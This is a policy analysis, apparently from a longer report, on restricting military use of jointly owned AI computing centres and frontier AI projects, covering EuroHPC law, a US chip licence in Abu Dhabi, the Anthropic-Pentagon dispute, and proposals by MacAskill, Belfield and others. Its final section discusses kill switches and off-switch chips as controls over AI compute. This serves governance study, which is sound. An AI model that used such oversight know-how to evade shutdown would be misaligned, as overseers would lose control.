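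Corin has already spent $150 million that it will not get back. If it withdrew under CERN's notice rule, it would keep contributing for up to two more years, at a cost of up to $30 million, while the software runs. Arden and Brava would then have to find another $15 million a year between them, which would be unwelcome but affordable. Corin's scientists would lose all access to the machines. With a veto, Corin could have stopped the software and kept using the centre.

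CERN's history suggests that the departure of a small contributor changes little. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983, and the laboratory kept building accelerators while it was away. In May 2009 Austria's science minister announced that the country would leave to save money. The announcement caused much more concern in Austria than at CERN. Austrian physicists protested, and the chancellor reversed the decision within two weeks.

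Corin's threat to leave would be stronger if its engineers left too, because they run the machines. Russia's position on the space station rested on the same kind of dependence. This leverage shrinks when the other partners train their own staff or buy a replacement, and using it also hurts the partner that leaves. Russia backed away from its announced departure, no doubt partly because it had no other station to go to.

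A small partner has more leverage from threatening to withdraw before construction, when its departure would remove funding and might force the others to redesign the project. After construction it has little left to withhold. A veto remains useful throughout, and a government can use it to block one job without giving up the rest of the project. A partner that leaves also loses access to the council and the records, which are its best source of information about what the others are doing. If the centre has already trained a military model, Corin cannot recover the weights by leaving.

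ESA's optional programmes give a dissatisfied state an option between the two. Corin could refuse to pay for military jobs and keep using the centre for everything else. That would satisfy a government concerned mainly with what its taxpayers finance, but not one that wants the work stopped.

A small partner that cannot obtain a general veto could therefore ask for one over new interpretations of the purpose clause, which would then need unanimous consent, as amendments do. At ESA, such a rule would have let any neutral member block the 2025 change. The larger members might have refused the rule for that reason, or moved the defence work to another agency. Corin could also pay in yearly instalments, each conditional on the existing interpretation, so that it can still withhold money when the others propose a new one.

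## Military use of shared computing centres

Partners in a shared computing centre may not know when they have a military job to refuse, because it arrives as a file and looks much like any other job. By contrast, Japan could have kept the US Navy's ocean camera off its space station platform by refusing to let anyone mount it. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, relies largely on rules about who may use its machines, and lets the EU itself judge when defence work should get access.

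### Why compute is hard to restrict

The chips in an AI computing centre mostly multiply and add large tables of numbers, whether the user is forecasting the weather, modelling a protein or training software to find tanks. Without technical checks on the jobs themselves, an operator sees who submitted a job, how many chips it used and for how long. An experienced operator can often guess from this what kind of program is running, but not what the user wants the results for.

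Machine time is also easy to divide. A centre with ten thousand chips supplies 240,000 chip-hours a day, so the two weeks that Arden's defence ministry requested come to 3.36 million. If the partners refuse, the ministry could pay several universities to submit 336 jobs of 10,000 chip-hours each. This would suit work made up of many separate runs, such as simulating a missile's flight in different winds, but it would work poorly for training one very large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

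Partners can give each country its own computing hours and let it decide which uses are allowed, much as the space station partners did with their laboratories. But Corin's engineers would still be running Arden's military jobs, on electricity that all three countries pay for.

Arden can even gain military capacity from the centre without running a military job there. If climate researchers fill Arden's national supercomputer, Arden can move their work to the shared centre and give the freed time on the national machine to its army. This resembles the American uranium swaps, in which the owners satisfy a restriction by exchanging equivalent goods. A purpose clause for the shared centre can't prevent this swap, since every job there is civil.

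### A civil model that the army adapts

A language model raises a further difficulty, because its users can take it away. Suppose Arden's national language institute, a civilian body, trains a model with 70 billion weights. The training text contains 15 trillion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight and token:

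6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If each chip completes 400 trillion useful operations a second, the job needs about 4.4 million chip-hours, or 18 days on the whole machine. The weights take up roughly 140 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

The institute uses the model to answer citizens' questions about pensions. A year later, Arden's defence ministry copies the weights to its own servers and trains the model further on a billion tokens of intercepted messages and targeting reports. By the same rule, this takes about 290 chip-hours, or less than five hours on 64 chips. The ministry now has a model that suggests artillery targets, and the shared centre did all but 1/15,000 of the computing needed to train it.

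The partners could apply any of the four tests for a proposed use.

| Test | What the partners see at the centre | Does the test catch the military use? |
|---|---|---|
| User | A civilian institute | No |
| Payer | A grant from the education ministry | No |
| Activity | General training on books and websites | No |
| Later use | Nothing at the time | Yes, if the partners find out |

The ministry's use fails only the later-use test, and Brava can rely on that test only if the agreement covers the weights. ITER's wording, which extends to technology "generated" under the agreement, would probably cover them. The ministry's use would then be a breach if "peaceful" is read as non-military. CERN's ban on "work for military requirements" would apply only if the institute had trained the model for the army.

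Brava would also have to find out what was run on a few dozen chips in a secure building. It might learn of the targeting model from a leak, or it might never learn of it.

The institute could publish the model's weights so that Arden's army would gain no exclusive advantage. CERN's duty to publish has a similar effect, but a published physics result usually needs years of engineering before it is useful in a weapon. By contrast, any army could download the model and adapt it the same week.

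Brava can best intervene before the weights leave the centre. It could ask for a veto over copies of large models, or insist that the weights stay on the shared machines and that users send their queries there. Either rule would hamper civil research, because scientists routinely copy models to study and improve them.

### Who owns and controls EuroHPC's machines

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is a public body based in Luxembourg. Its members are the EU, the EU's member states, several other countries and two industry associations. *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* contains its main rules.

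EuroHPC owns its largest supercomputers outright and co-owns its mid-range machines. The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running the largest machines, and up to 35 per cent for the mid-range ones. The host country, or a group of countries led by it, pays the rest. A local computing centre operates each machine.

Access time is divided in proportion to funding. If the EU pays half the cost of a machine, it gets half the hours, which EuroHPC's Governing Board allocates to users across Europe. The countries that paid the other half divide the remaining hours among themselves.

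The European Commission casts the EU's votes, which always make up half the board's total, so no decision can pass without its support. When the board decides on buying or operating a particular machine, the states that helped pay for it share the other half in proportion to their contributions. Such a decision needs 75 per cent of all votes, including those of absent members.

Suppose Arden, Brava and Corin belonged to the EU and split the national half of a machine's cost 60 to 25 to 15. Arden would have 30 per cent of the votes, Brava 12.5 and Corin 7.5. The Commission and Arden could pass anything with their combined 80 per cent, but the Commission, Brava and Corin would fall short with 70. Arden would have a veto, and the votes of Brava and Corin could never change a result. Any state that pays more than half of the national contribution is in Arden's position.

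Each state also has a veto over the use of its own national contributions for applicants established on its territory. Corin could use this veto to refuse a grant to a Corinian company that wanted to develop military software. But the veto concerns Corin's money, so Corin could not use it to stop a German company from running such software on a shared machine.

### What EuroHPC's rules allow armed forces to do

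The 2021 regulation required the use of EuroHPC's machines to "focus on civilian applications". This was weaker than a ban on military use, since a machine used for military work a tenth of the time is still used mainly for civilian work. According to the preamble, civilian applications could include dual-use work in cybersecurity.

Article 17(9) provides a separate route for defence. If the EU asks, EuroHPC's executive director "shall grant direct access" for cases that the EU considers essential for its security and defence. The director cannot refuse. The EU thus has the right to decide on defence access, as each space station partner did for its own laboratory, although here other governments have helped to pay for the machine. A national army can't use this route unless the EU makes the request.

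The limits have since loosened. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) removed the words about civilian applications from Article 16. Most machines must still serve mainly publicly funded research, public sector applications and innovation by smaller companies. A defence ministry is part of the public sector, so it could argue that its jobs qualify. The 2021 preamble still refers to a civilian focus, but, like the preamble to the Almelo treaty, it is weak support for limiting military use.

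Article 3 now also requires EuroHPC to promote technologies for systems that address "security-use needs", alongside scientific, social, environmental and industrial ones. The regulation does not define the phrase, but it plainly covers work such as detecting cyberattacks. Legislators probably did not mean "security" alone to cover all of defence, because the regulation refers elsewhere to "security and defence interests" and Article 17(9) also names both. A government might still read the phrase to include defence, but it is better evidence that EuroHPC may build systems for police and cybersecurity agencies than that it may build them for armies.

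A neutral country could not have vetoed these changes, because EU governments can amend EuroHPC's rules by qualified majority after consulting the European Parliament. Norway, which takes part in EuroHPC but is outside the EU, had no vote on the amendment. The amendment is consistent with another recent EU change, which opened the Digital Europe programme to dual-use projects.

The regulation leaves the detailed conditions for defence access to the Governing Board. As a guiding principle, experts review applications for ordinary free access to the EU's hours in open competition. Most users who receive free time, other than smaller companies, must also share what they learn. Even without a ban, these conditions would be unattractive to an army that wants to keep its results secret. But the countries distribute their own hours, so a defence ministry would gain more by asking its own government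 for time.

Hosts must keep certified records of running costs and access times and report each year on how users used the hours. The board monitors the EU's hours by country and category of user. These measures could reveal that a defence ministry had used the machine, or that one country had taken too much time. But the hosting and audit rules do not require anyone to compare the job that ran with the application the experts approved. If a university obtained time for fluid dynamics and used it to simulate a cruise missile, its record of hours would still look correct.

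### Outsiders in the AI gigafactories

The 2026 amendment lets EuroHPC support *AI gigafactories*, very large centres for training and running AI models. The Council of the European Union expects the next generation of frontier AI to need at least three to four times as many advanced chips as EuroHPC's most powerful AI centres now have. Private consortia will build and run the gigafactories, and public money will cover less than half of the cost.

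The EU may pay up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and participating states must at least match its contribution. If both pay 17 per cent, the consortium pays the remaining 66 per cent and all the running costs. The EU and the states receive access time in proportion to what they paid, so the consortium keeps about two thirds of that time in this example.

Article 12b restricts who may join or represent a consortium. The company or body that represents it must have its headquarters in the EU and be under European control. Each call for bids must limit membership to organisations from participating states, from specified countries associated with EU programmes, or from other countries that pose no problem for the EU's security and defence interests. A call may also admit organisations from elsewhere if they meet extra security requirements.

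A country outside EuroHPC can get better terms for its companies by signing an *AI gigafactory Cooperation Agreement*. The agreement would specify when companies controlled from that country may join a consortium or use a gigafactory, and the usual restrictions on joining would in principle no longer apply to them. If Canada signed one, for example, a Canadian cloud company could bid as part of a consortium without first meeting the usual requirements for outsiders. The regulation does not require the other country to promise peaceful use in return, though EuroHPC could ask for this in the negotiations.

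Each gigafactory must also have a public governance body made up of the Commission and the states that fund it. The consortium needs this body's approval before it makes an access agreement with a foreign organisation that might raise security concerns. It also needs approval to change the owner, move critical assets out of the EU or significantly change the gigafactory's "strategic purpose".

These rules cover foreign influence much more fully than military use. A consortium would probably have to ask before selling computing time to a hospital group controlled from China, but it could sell the same hours to a French missile manufacturer without asking, unless the contract was large enough to change the gigafactory's purpose. A state that wanted a gigafactory limited to civil use would need to write that limit into the *hosting agreement*, the contract between EuroHPC and the consortium's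 representative.

The Governing Board must adopt specific rules on security projects' access to the EU's share of computing time. Such a decision needs the votes of the Commission and of at least 55 per cent of the member states, representing at least 65 per cent of their total population. Austria, Ireland and Malta, which are all neutral, could not block it even if they voted together. If the hosting agreement contained a civil-use clause, EuroHPC could enforce it before the EU Court of Justice, which has jurisdiction over disputes about the agreement.

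### An American licence in Abu Dhabi

A government can also control the use of a computing centre that it neither owns nor hosts. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and the two governments agreed that American companies would operate data centres there. Exporting the advanced chips to the campus requires a US licence. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on condition that the company met security and reporting requirements.

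The United Arab Emirates supplies the site and much of the money, but the US government controls the export of the chips and can attach conditions to their use. American officials have worried mainly that chips or computing time might reach China. The Commerce Department does not publish individual licences, so outsiders can't tell whether the terms also limit work for the Emirati armed forces.

The US government can suspend or revoke an export licence without notice. This would stop new deliveries but would not remove chips already in Abu Dhabi. However, American companies that operate machines there must still obey American law, so the government could probably make them cut off a customer. This gives it some control over operations as well as supply.

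This arrangement resembles the one-sided American draft of February 1987 for the space station. Europe and Japan could refuse that draft because NASA wanted their laboratories and money. The Emirates had less bargaining power because it wanted chips it could not easily get elsewhere. It can still close the site or cut the power, but it would lose the use of its own investment.

Because the United States alone decides, it avoids the deadlocks of a council and can respond quickly if it suspects that a customer is a front. The host has to accept that a new American administration may change the terms. Like other restrictions on machines, export conditions that cover only chips and customers would not prevent an Emirati laboratory from training a civil model on the campus and giving the weights to the army, as in Arden.

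### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

Private suppliers sometimes ask for use restrictions too. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The two sides then disagreed over wider military use. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the department said it must be free to use technology it acquires for any lawful purpose and would not let a private vendor dictate operational uses (Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*).

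"Any lawful purpose" would in practice leave the department to judge each use, because its own lawyers would first decide what was lawful. Anthropic's terms would have excluded two kinds of use even if the department judged them lawful. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes operational decisions and said the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas". This resembles the rule at Pine Gap, where Australia approves functions but not individual taskings. Someone would still have to judge borderline cases, such as a drone that gives a soldier two seconds to cancel each shot.

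In March 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The department relied on two laws, and courts have disagreed about the resulting designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as retaliation for the company's public criticism. She wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

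On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block work the department considered authorised (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Lin had found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models already deployed in national security systems. Her finding is stronger evidence against the risk of sudden interference than against the risk of a design change, because a supplier without such access can still build new limits into the next version.

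Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, given how it has treated similar rulings since 2018. The press had reported no decision by early December, so the second designation remained in force.

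The two sides also describe the limits differently. In a November television interview, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, which is much broader than the two exclusions in the court cases. The quotation comes from a repost on a weak source, Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and Michael had an interest in making the terms sound unworkable. Still, if the department and Anthropic cannot agree on what the terms forbid, they are unlikely to agree on who should apply them.

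Neither ruling gave Anthropic the right to make the department accept its limits. The company could refuse to sell on other terms, and the department could buy elsewhere. Brava is in a stronger position at the shared centre, because it owns part of the machines and Arden can't replace it by changing supplier. Arden's generals might still conclude, as the Pentagon did, that they shouldn't depend on a model if Brava can stop them from using it. They would then keep their most important work on their own servers, where Brava has no vote.

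## Proposals for jointly owned frontier AI projects

Brava can vote on the jobs that run at the shared computing centre, but it has no vote on what Arden does with a model after taking it home. If the three countries owned the model together, they could also agree on how it is used later. Several researchers have proposed joint ownership for frontier AI. Most have written far more about cost and security than about what the partners' armed forces could do with the models.

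An early example is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in October 2023. *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. The consortium would have been the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would have banned such work everywhere else. The proposal did not address whether governments would agree to a ban. Later designs usually begin with a smaller group of friendly countries, which is more plausible but leaves more rivals outside.

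### Members, money and sites

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposes a civilian "CERN for AI". A few companies and countries would first develop secure chips and data centres together, then work on safety, and only then combine their resources to build more capable models. He wants the United States to lead from the start and hopes that every country will eventually join. Members would raise their contributions in turn. One company might commit 1 per cent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then go to 3 per cent. This limits what each member risks at each step, but the changing contributions are not a stable basis for allocating votes.

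The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has designed a jointly owned frontier AI project for Europe. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues) puts the cost at €30–35 billion over three years. The later *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to organise the institution. Other countries could later become partial members, which would pay less and take part only in less sensitive research.

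In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and large technology companies. His model is the US-led F-35 fighter programme, which allies joined in tiers. Those that paid more got better access to the technology and the contracts.

By contrast, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized states, which it calls "bridge powers", build frontier models without the United States or China. It leaves the choice of founding members open.

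In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill described an "Intelsat for AGI" in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He left out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later. Members would buy shares in the project, which would hire one or more existing AI companies to build its models.

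| Design | First members | Money | Votes | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian "CERN for AI" | United States, close allies and companies | No budget | Left open | Left open, possibly several sites |
| European "CERN for AI" | EU and European Economic Area countries, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | €30–35 billion over three years | Partly by investment, with a supermajority for major decisions | One research centre and one to five computing centres |
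| US-led allied partnership | United States, allied democracies and companies | Hundreds of billions of dollars or more | The United States decides | United States |
| Partnership of mid-sized states | Left open, without the United States and China | Tens of billions of dollars for infrastructure | Left open | A few core sites |
| Intelsat for AGI | United States and eight allies | No total | By shares, with two thirds for major decisions | Half the computing power in the United States, half in other founding countries |

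The sums in the table cover different things and are based on rough estimates. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading cluster of AI chips will cost about $21 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, and that a single training run will cost about $6.6 billion. They warn that their method has significant limitations and quote Belfield, who expects the 2028 cluster to cost between $10 billion and $100 billion.

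The European design sets aside about €25 billion for data centres. On the lower projection, that would pay for roughly one leading cluster in 2028. The chips last about four years, so Petropoulos and colleagues want members to commit money for much longer than the first three years. They note that CERN's members must stay for at least seven years. A partner that will have to keep paying for that long has good reason to settle the permitted uses before it signs.

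### What armed forces could do with the models

Brundage is the only one of these designers who starts from a civilian purpose, and he is unsure how to maintain it. He calls the question of military uses one of the hardest parts of the plan. He suggests that governments might negotiate separate arms-control agreements for less advanced AI, or that the project might accept defensive military work and spread the results widely. He also suggests that the project could give some of its technology to intelligence services to help them find secret rival projects, provided that this did not damage its neutrality.

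That last suggestion would immediately test a civilian purpose clause. An intelligence service that receives a model to look for hidden data centres could also use it to choose targets for an air strike. The members would need to decide whether the first use is civilian and how to prevent the second. He does not say which member would have the determination right.

Petropoulos and colleagues set no rule on military use. They treat dual-use research, such as cyber defence work that someone could repurpose for attacks, as a security problem. They would give sensitive work to a closed in-house team instead of a network of universities. This arrangement would control who sees the research but not what members do with it, and a member's defence ministry might well pass the security checks. Some defence use seems to be intended, since Juijn and colleagues want the institution to help Europe respond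 to threats such as cyberwarfare.

The European design includes a way of releasing models that could support a use restriction. The institution would publish its less dangerous models and license the weights of riskier ones to approved companies. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own machines and answer customers' queries there. No member would need a copy of those models' weights, so the institution could refuse a military customer or cut one off. But the design includes this method to prevent theft and misuse by outsiders, and doesn't apply it to the members' own armies.

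The proposed legal form, an EU joint undertaking like EuroHPC, would also weaken any restriction the members agreed on, because EU governments can amend the founding regulation by qualified majority. Britain, Switzerland and Canada would be founding members with votes on the board, but they would have no vote on the regulation. A non-EU founder that wanted a lasting civil-use clause would therefore need a separate treaty with the EU.

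Belfield lists "peaceful" among the qualities of a good project, meaning that the project should not provoke instability or war, for example by making another state fear for its security. The treaties use the word differently. A project could meet Belfield's standard while supplying every member's army. In his F-35 comparison, the United States has first access to the advanced capabilities and gains the most for its defence, and he sets no limit on military use.

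He argues that an adversary would be less afraid of a surprise attack from an allied project, because Washington would struggle to win over its allies and the companies in secret. This is persuasive only if Washington needs their agreement, and in his design Washington would just inform or consult them before deciding. An adversary would therefore have to rely on the allies to protest, leak or walk out. He also argues, more convincingly, that a joint project would have to tell its members when it planned a large training run and how much computing power the run would use, and that it could show an adversary some of that information.

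Abecassis and colleagues expect their proposed partnership to strengthen its members' military capabilities, and they don't propose restricting military use. They cite use restrictions as a reason to build a model. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits most military applications, and they argue that defence planners should not depend on a system if someone else can withdraw the right to use it. A mid-sized state that joined for this reason would probably resist giving its partners a veto over military use, because several partners could then block that use instead of one supplier.

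They also leave open how members would get the finished model, though they assume licensing for the sake of illustration. Licensing is harder to combine with a use restriction than central operation, because each member would receive a copy of the weights and could adapt the model in private, as Arden's defence ministry did. If a central body ran the model for everyone, the members could at least see which ministry was a customer.

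MacAskill's draft treaty comes closest to limiting the use of force. It promises members, and outside countries in good standing, that nobody will use the project's AI "to violate any country's national sovereignty". This resembles the non-aggressive reading of "peaceful purposes", so it would forbid planning an invasion with the model but not defensive military work. The draft has no other rule on members' own military use. It also does not specify who would judge a disputed case, so that would depend on the voting rules.

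### MacAskill's voting arithmetic

Votes in MacAskill's proposed project would be allocated according to shares. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would be reserved for all countries in good standing, with half divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23 per cent would be offered for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

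The United States has 52 per cent of the votes. It can therefore pass ordinary decisions alone, since they need a simple majority, and block any major decision, since those need two thirds.

The United States has 52 per cent of the vote, so it needs another 14.7 percentage points to pass a decision that requires a two-thirds majority. The other eight founders have 15 points between them, which brings all nine to 67 per cent, a third of a point more than they need. If the eight allies divided their shares equally, each would have about 1.9 points. If Canada then refused its support, the other founders would have 65.1 per cent and would need another 1.5 points from countries outside the founding group.

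Canada would not have a veto, because France or India might have bought enough shares to supply the missing votes. Canada could still gain some leverage by refusing, since the United States would have to bargain with an outsider for those votes.

These figures assume that every share carries a vote, but companies and individuals would receive profits without votes. The more shares they buy, the fewer votes are needed to reach two thirds. The table gives three cases, in percentage points of the project's shares.

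| Shares held by companies | Shares with votes | Two thirds of those votes | What the United States needs beyond its 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 66.7 | 14.7 |
| 11.5 | 88.5 | 59.0 | 7.0 |
| 23 | 77 | 51.3 | Nothing |

If companies bought all 23 points, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, which is enough votes to pass major decisions alone. The same would be true before anyone had bought the shares on offer, unless the project counted unsold shares in the total.

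The 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing may not carry votes either. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and most of these countries would not be members. If they had no votes, the United States alone would hold two thirds of the votes once companies had bought 12 of the 23 percentage points.

In MacAskill's summary, a major decision also needs the agreement of two thirds of the founders, but his draft treaty omits this condition. With the condition, six of the nine founders must agree, so the United States needs the support of five others, and any four can block it. New Zealand, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands could together stop the release of a model's weights, however few shares they held. Under the draft treaty they could not, and the United States might sometimes be able to rewrite the treaty alone, because amending it is itself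 a major decision.

He calls the note work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong, so the omission may be unintentional. The allies would still be wise to insist on the second condition, because it is their only protection that doesn't depend on who buys the shares. They could also ask for the threshold to be two thirds of all shares, including those without votes. The United States would then always need 14.7 percentage points from other countries, but deadlock would be more likely.

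Which decisions count as major matters as much as the size of the majority needed to approve them. Major decisions include the choice of AI company, the deployment of a model, the release of its weights and the limits on how a model may behave. One suggested limit is that the AI must not be loyal to any single country. Suppose the members have already approved a model for general use and the US Air Force asks to plan missions with it. If this counts as a new deployment, four allies could block it under the summary's rule, but if it counts as an ordinary decision, the United States can approve its own request.

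The draft does not assign the power to classify a decision as major. If a simple majority settled the question, the United States would win that vote too. The members could copy Intelsat's later rule, under which governors with one vote each could overrule a classification. Adding military use to the list of major decisions would be simpler.

### Shares in a company instead of a treaty

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that companies develop AGI and that governments encourage people and states around the world to buy shares in those companies. The companies would improve their corporate governance and work within a framework set by government, and investors would get better protection against expropriation. He considers this more practical than a project modelled on CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI arrives soon.

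Shares in an AI company would give a small country a claim on its income but much less control over how its AI is used. If Brava's pension fund owned 5 per cent of an American AI company, it would receive 5 per cent of the dividends and perhaps 5 per cent of the votes at shareholders' meetings. Managers usually choose the customers, so Brava could not stop a contract with the US Air Force. The US government also has power over the company that no shareholder has. As Belfield notes, the Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to complete its orders before anyone else's.

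Bostrom's approach suits a government that mainly fears missing out on the wealth from AI, and a country can often buy shares without waiting for others to negotiate a treaty. MacAskill combines the two approaches by selling shares to private investors while reserving the votes for governments, although this could give the United States two thirds of the votes.

### The case against a joint project

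A joint project may distract governments from agreeing to binding limits on AI. Diplomats have limited time, and a government that has invested billions in a project has less reason to accept a rule that would slow the project. A treaty limit could cover companies and countries outside the project, which an internal vote on a model's use would not.

Some of the designers reply that the project would help make limits acceptable. MacAskill would forbid members from training a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval. This limit is about 160 times the computing used for Arden's language model, so Arden could still train a model like that one at home. Countries outside the project that respected the limit would receive a share of the profits, restricted access to the project's models and the right to trade in AI products. Belfield would support his partnership with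 an international inspection agency and an agreement to withhold the most advanced chips from countries without proper regulation.

This works well for limits on training because it offers outsiders something in return for restraint, but it does less to limit use. A government could comply with the training limit and the inspections while its army used the approved model freely.

The project may also come too late. Abecassis and colleagues report that US companies were expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. At that rate, they would spend the European design's three-year budget in about seven weeks. Belfield adds that buyers would order the current generation of chips while governments were still planning, so the project would have to wait for the next one. He accepts that institutions of this kind may take years or decades to build.

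Petropoulos and colleagues answer that EuroHPC began work only ten months after the Commission proposed it. But EuroHPC had an existing legal basis in the EU and did not require governments to share control of a frontier model. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership could approach the frontier without matching American spending, by choosing promising methods that need less computing power. They add that even if it fell short, its members would keep the data centres, the data and the researchers they had attracted.

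MacAskill replies more modestly that a sudden event might change political opinion, and governments would then need a plan already worked out. Drafting one takes little effort, so he considers this reason enough to do it. However, governments that set up a project in a crisis would be tempted to postpone decisions about military use. The space station partners, who had no reason to hurry, argued about military use for almost two years.

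A more serious worry is that one dominant project would concentrate power. If several companies build comparable models, customers can leave a company that abuses its position, and governments can use one company's model to check another's. Brundage accepts that a badly designed project could make matters much worse, but replies that the members could put the most capable AI in one institution while dividing control over it. They might require wider approval for riskier decisions and let randomly chosen citizens make some of them.

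MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because few democratic leaders want authoritarian power and a coalition's actions depend on what most of its leaders want. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10 per cent chance of wanting to abuse the AI, the chance that at least five would want to would be less than 1 in 1,000. The chances are not actually independent, since political movements spread among allies.

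The calculation also assumes that the nine have equal votes. In his design, the American president's representative can pass every ordinary decision alone, so the risk for those decisions is still 10 per cent. The coalition protects its members only on major decisions, and reliably only if the treaty includes the rule about two thirds of the founders.

Belfield gives US allies no formal votes because he thinks Washington might refuse to join on any terms that gave them real control. The allies could still state their views and threaten to leave. He contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, where he says allies had no part in decisions. That overlooks the veto Britain held under the Quebec Agreement, though Britain lost that veto once it depended on American help.

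MacAskill thinks the United States might accept some limits in return for its allies' money, researchers and chip technology. The Netherlands could also threaten to withhold the lithography machines that chip factories need, or a group of countries could threaten to start a rival project. He admits that many of these demands are very unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close. Belfield doubts that a rival project is a fully credible threat, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for defence against China.

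MacAskill adds that the threats need not be very credible, because the allies would ask for so little. Such modest demands make American consent more plausible but also reduce what the allies gain. With 52 per cent of the votes, Washington would give up control only over the listed decisions. An ally that cares mainly about military use should therefore focus its bargaining on getting that subject listed, even if it must accept a smaller share of the profits.

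The designs that leave out the United States avoid this negotiation but still depend on American chips. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their plan assumes continued access to US companies' hardware. The US government could attach conditions to chip sales, as it did in Abu Dhabi, or block sales for the next data centre, even without a vote in the partnership.

### What mid-sized states have pooled so far

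Governments have so far shared research money and computing time, but on a much smaller scale than any of these designs. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, Canada contributed €99.3 million to join Horizon Europe, which is about 0.3 per cent of the budget they propose. Britain has joined EuroHPC, and the EU is preparing its AI gigafactories. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer is a national project, though Belfield thinks an allied partnership could complement or replace such machines.

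None of these arrangements gives the participating states joint ownership of a frontier model, and the arrangements' use limits come from the EU's general rules. Canadian researchers with ordinary Horizon Europe grants must use them for civil work. Britain and Norway have no vote when EU governments amend EuroHPC's regulation.

France and Britain have tried something closer to a shared model. Abecassis and colleagues describe work by GENCI, the French national supercomputing agency, and the University of Bristol on *federated learning*, in which each computing centre trains a model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the weights. The partners then combine these changes. Neither country has to hand over its data or let the other run its machines.

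Each partner can refuse to train a military model on its own computers, much as Japan could refuse an experiment in its own laboratory on the space station. The refusal would work only until the partners had finished a model together, because each would then normally have a copy of the combined weights and could adapt it for its own army.

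## Building limits and vetoes into hardware and software

The voting rules in MacAskill's proposal protect the allies only as long as the United States obeys them. Half of the project's computing power would be on American soil, so an American government could take over those data centres and ignore the votes. In his note for Forethought, MacAskill proposes two safeguards against this. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to "kill switches" at the data centres. "If technically feasible", the project would also encrypt the model weights and distribute parts to the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

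Other researchers have designed chips and sensors that reveal what kind of job a computing centre has run. Devices like these would make a partner less dependent on the host's good faith, because a breach would stop the machines, leave the model weights unreadable or set off an alarm. Engineers have tested some of the parts, mostly on a small scale.

### Shutdown switches

The crudest kind of shutdown switch cuts the electricity. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which include shutdown switches. They consider a complete power cut a dependable last resort if all the chips are in monitored buildings, because an operator can turn off a whole building from one point.

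If each of the nine founders had its own switch, each would have a veto. Under MacAskill's voting rules, an ally needs three others to block a major decision. With its own switch, New Zealand could turn off the machines by itself, over any issue and at any time, and so could anyone who stole access to the switch.

Such a veto is also hard to apply to a single use of the model. If Canada used its switch to stop the US Air Force from planning missions with the model, it would also cut off the Canadian hospitals that relied on the model. Canada would probably save the switch for an emergency, such as the American takeover that MacAskill fears. But a government that had seized the site could disconnect the switch.

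In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes chips that stop working unless someone keeps authorizing them to run. He reasons that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip if its holder has shielded it and disconnected it from the internet. The EU similarly lets the keys of a captured Galileo receiver expire.

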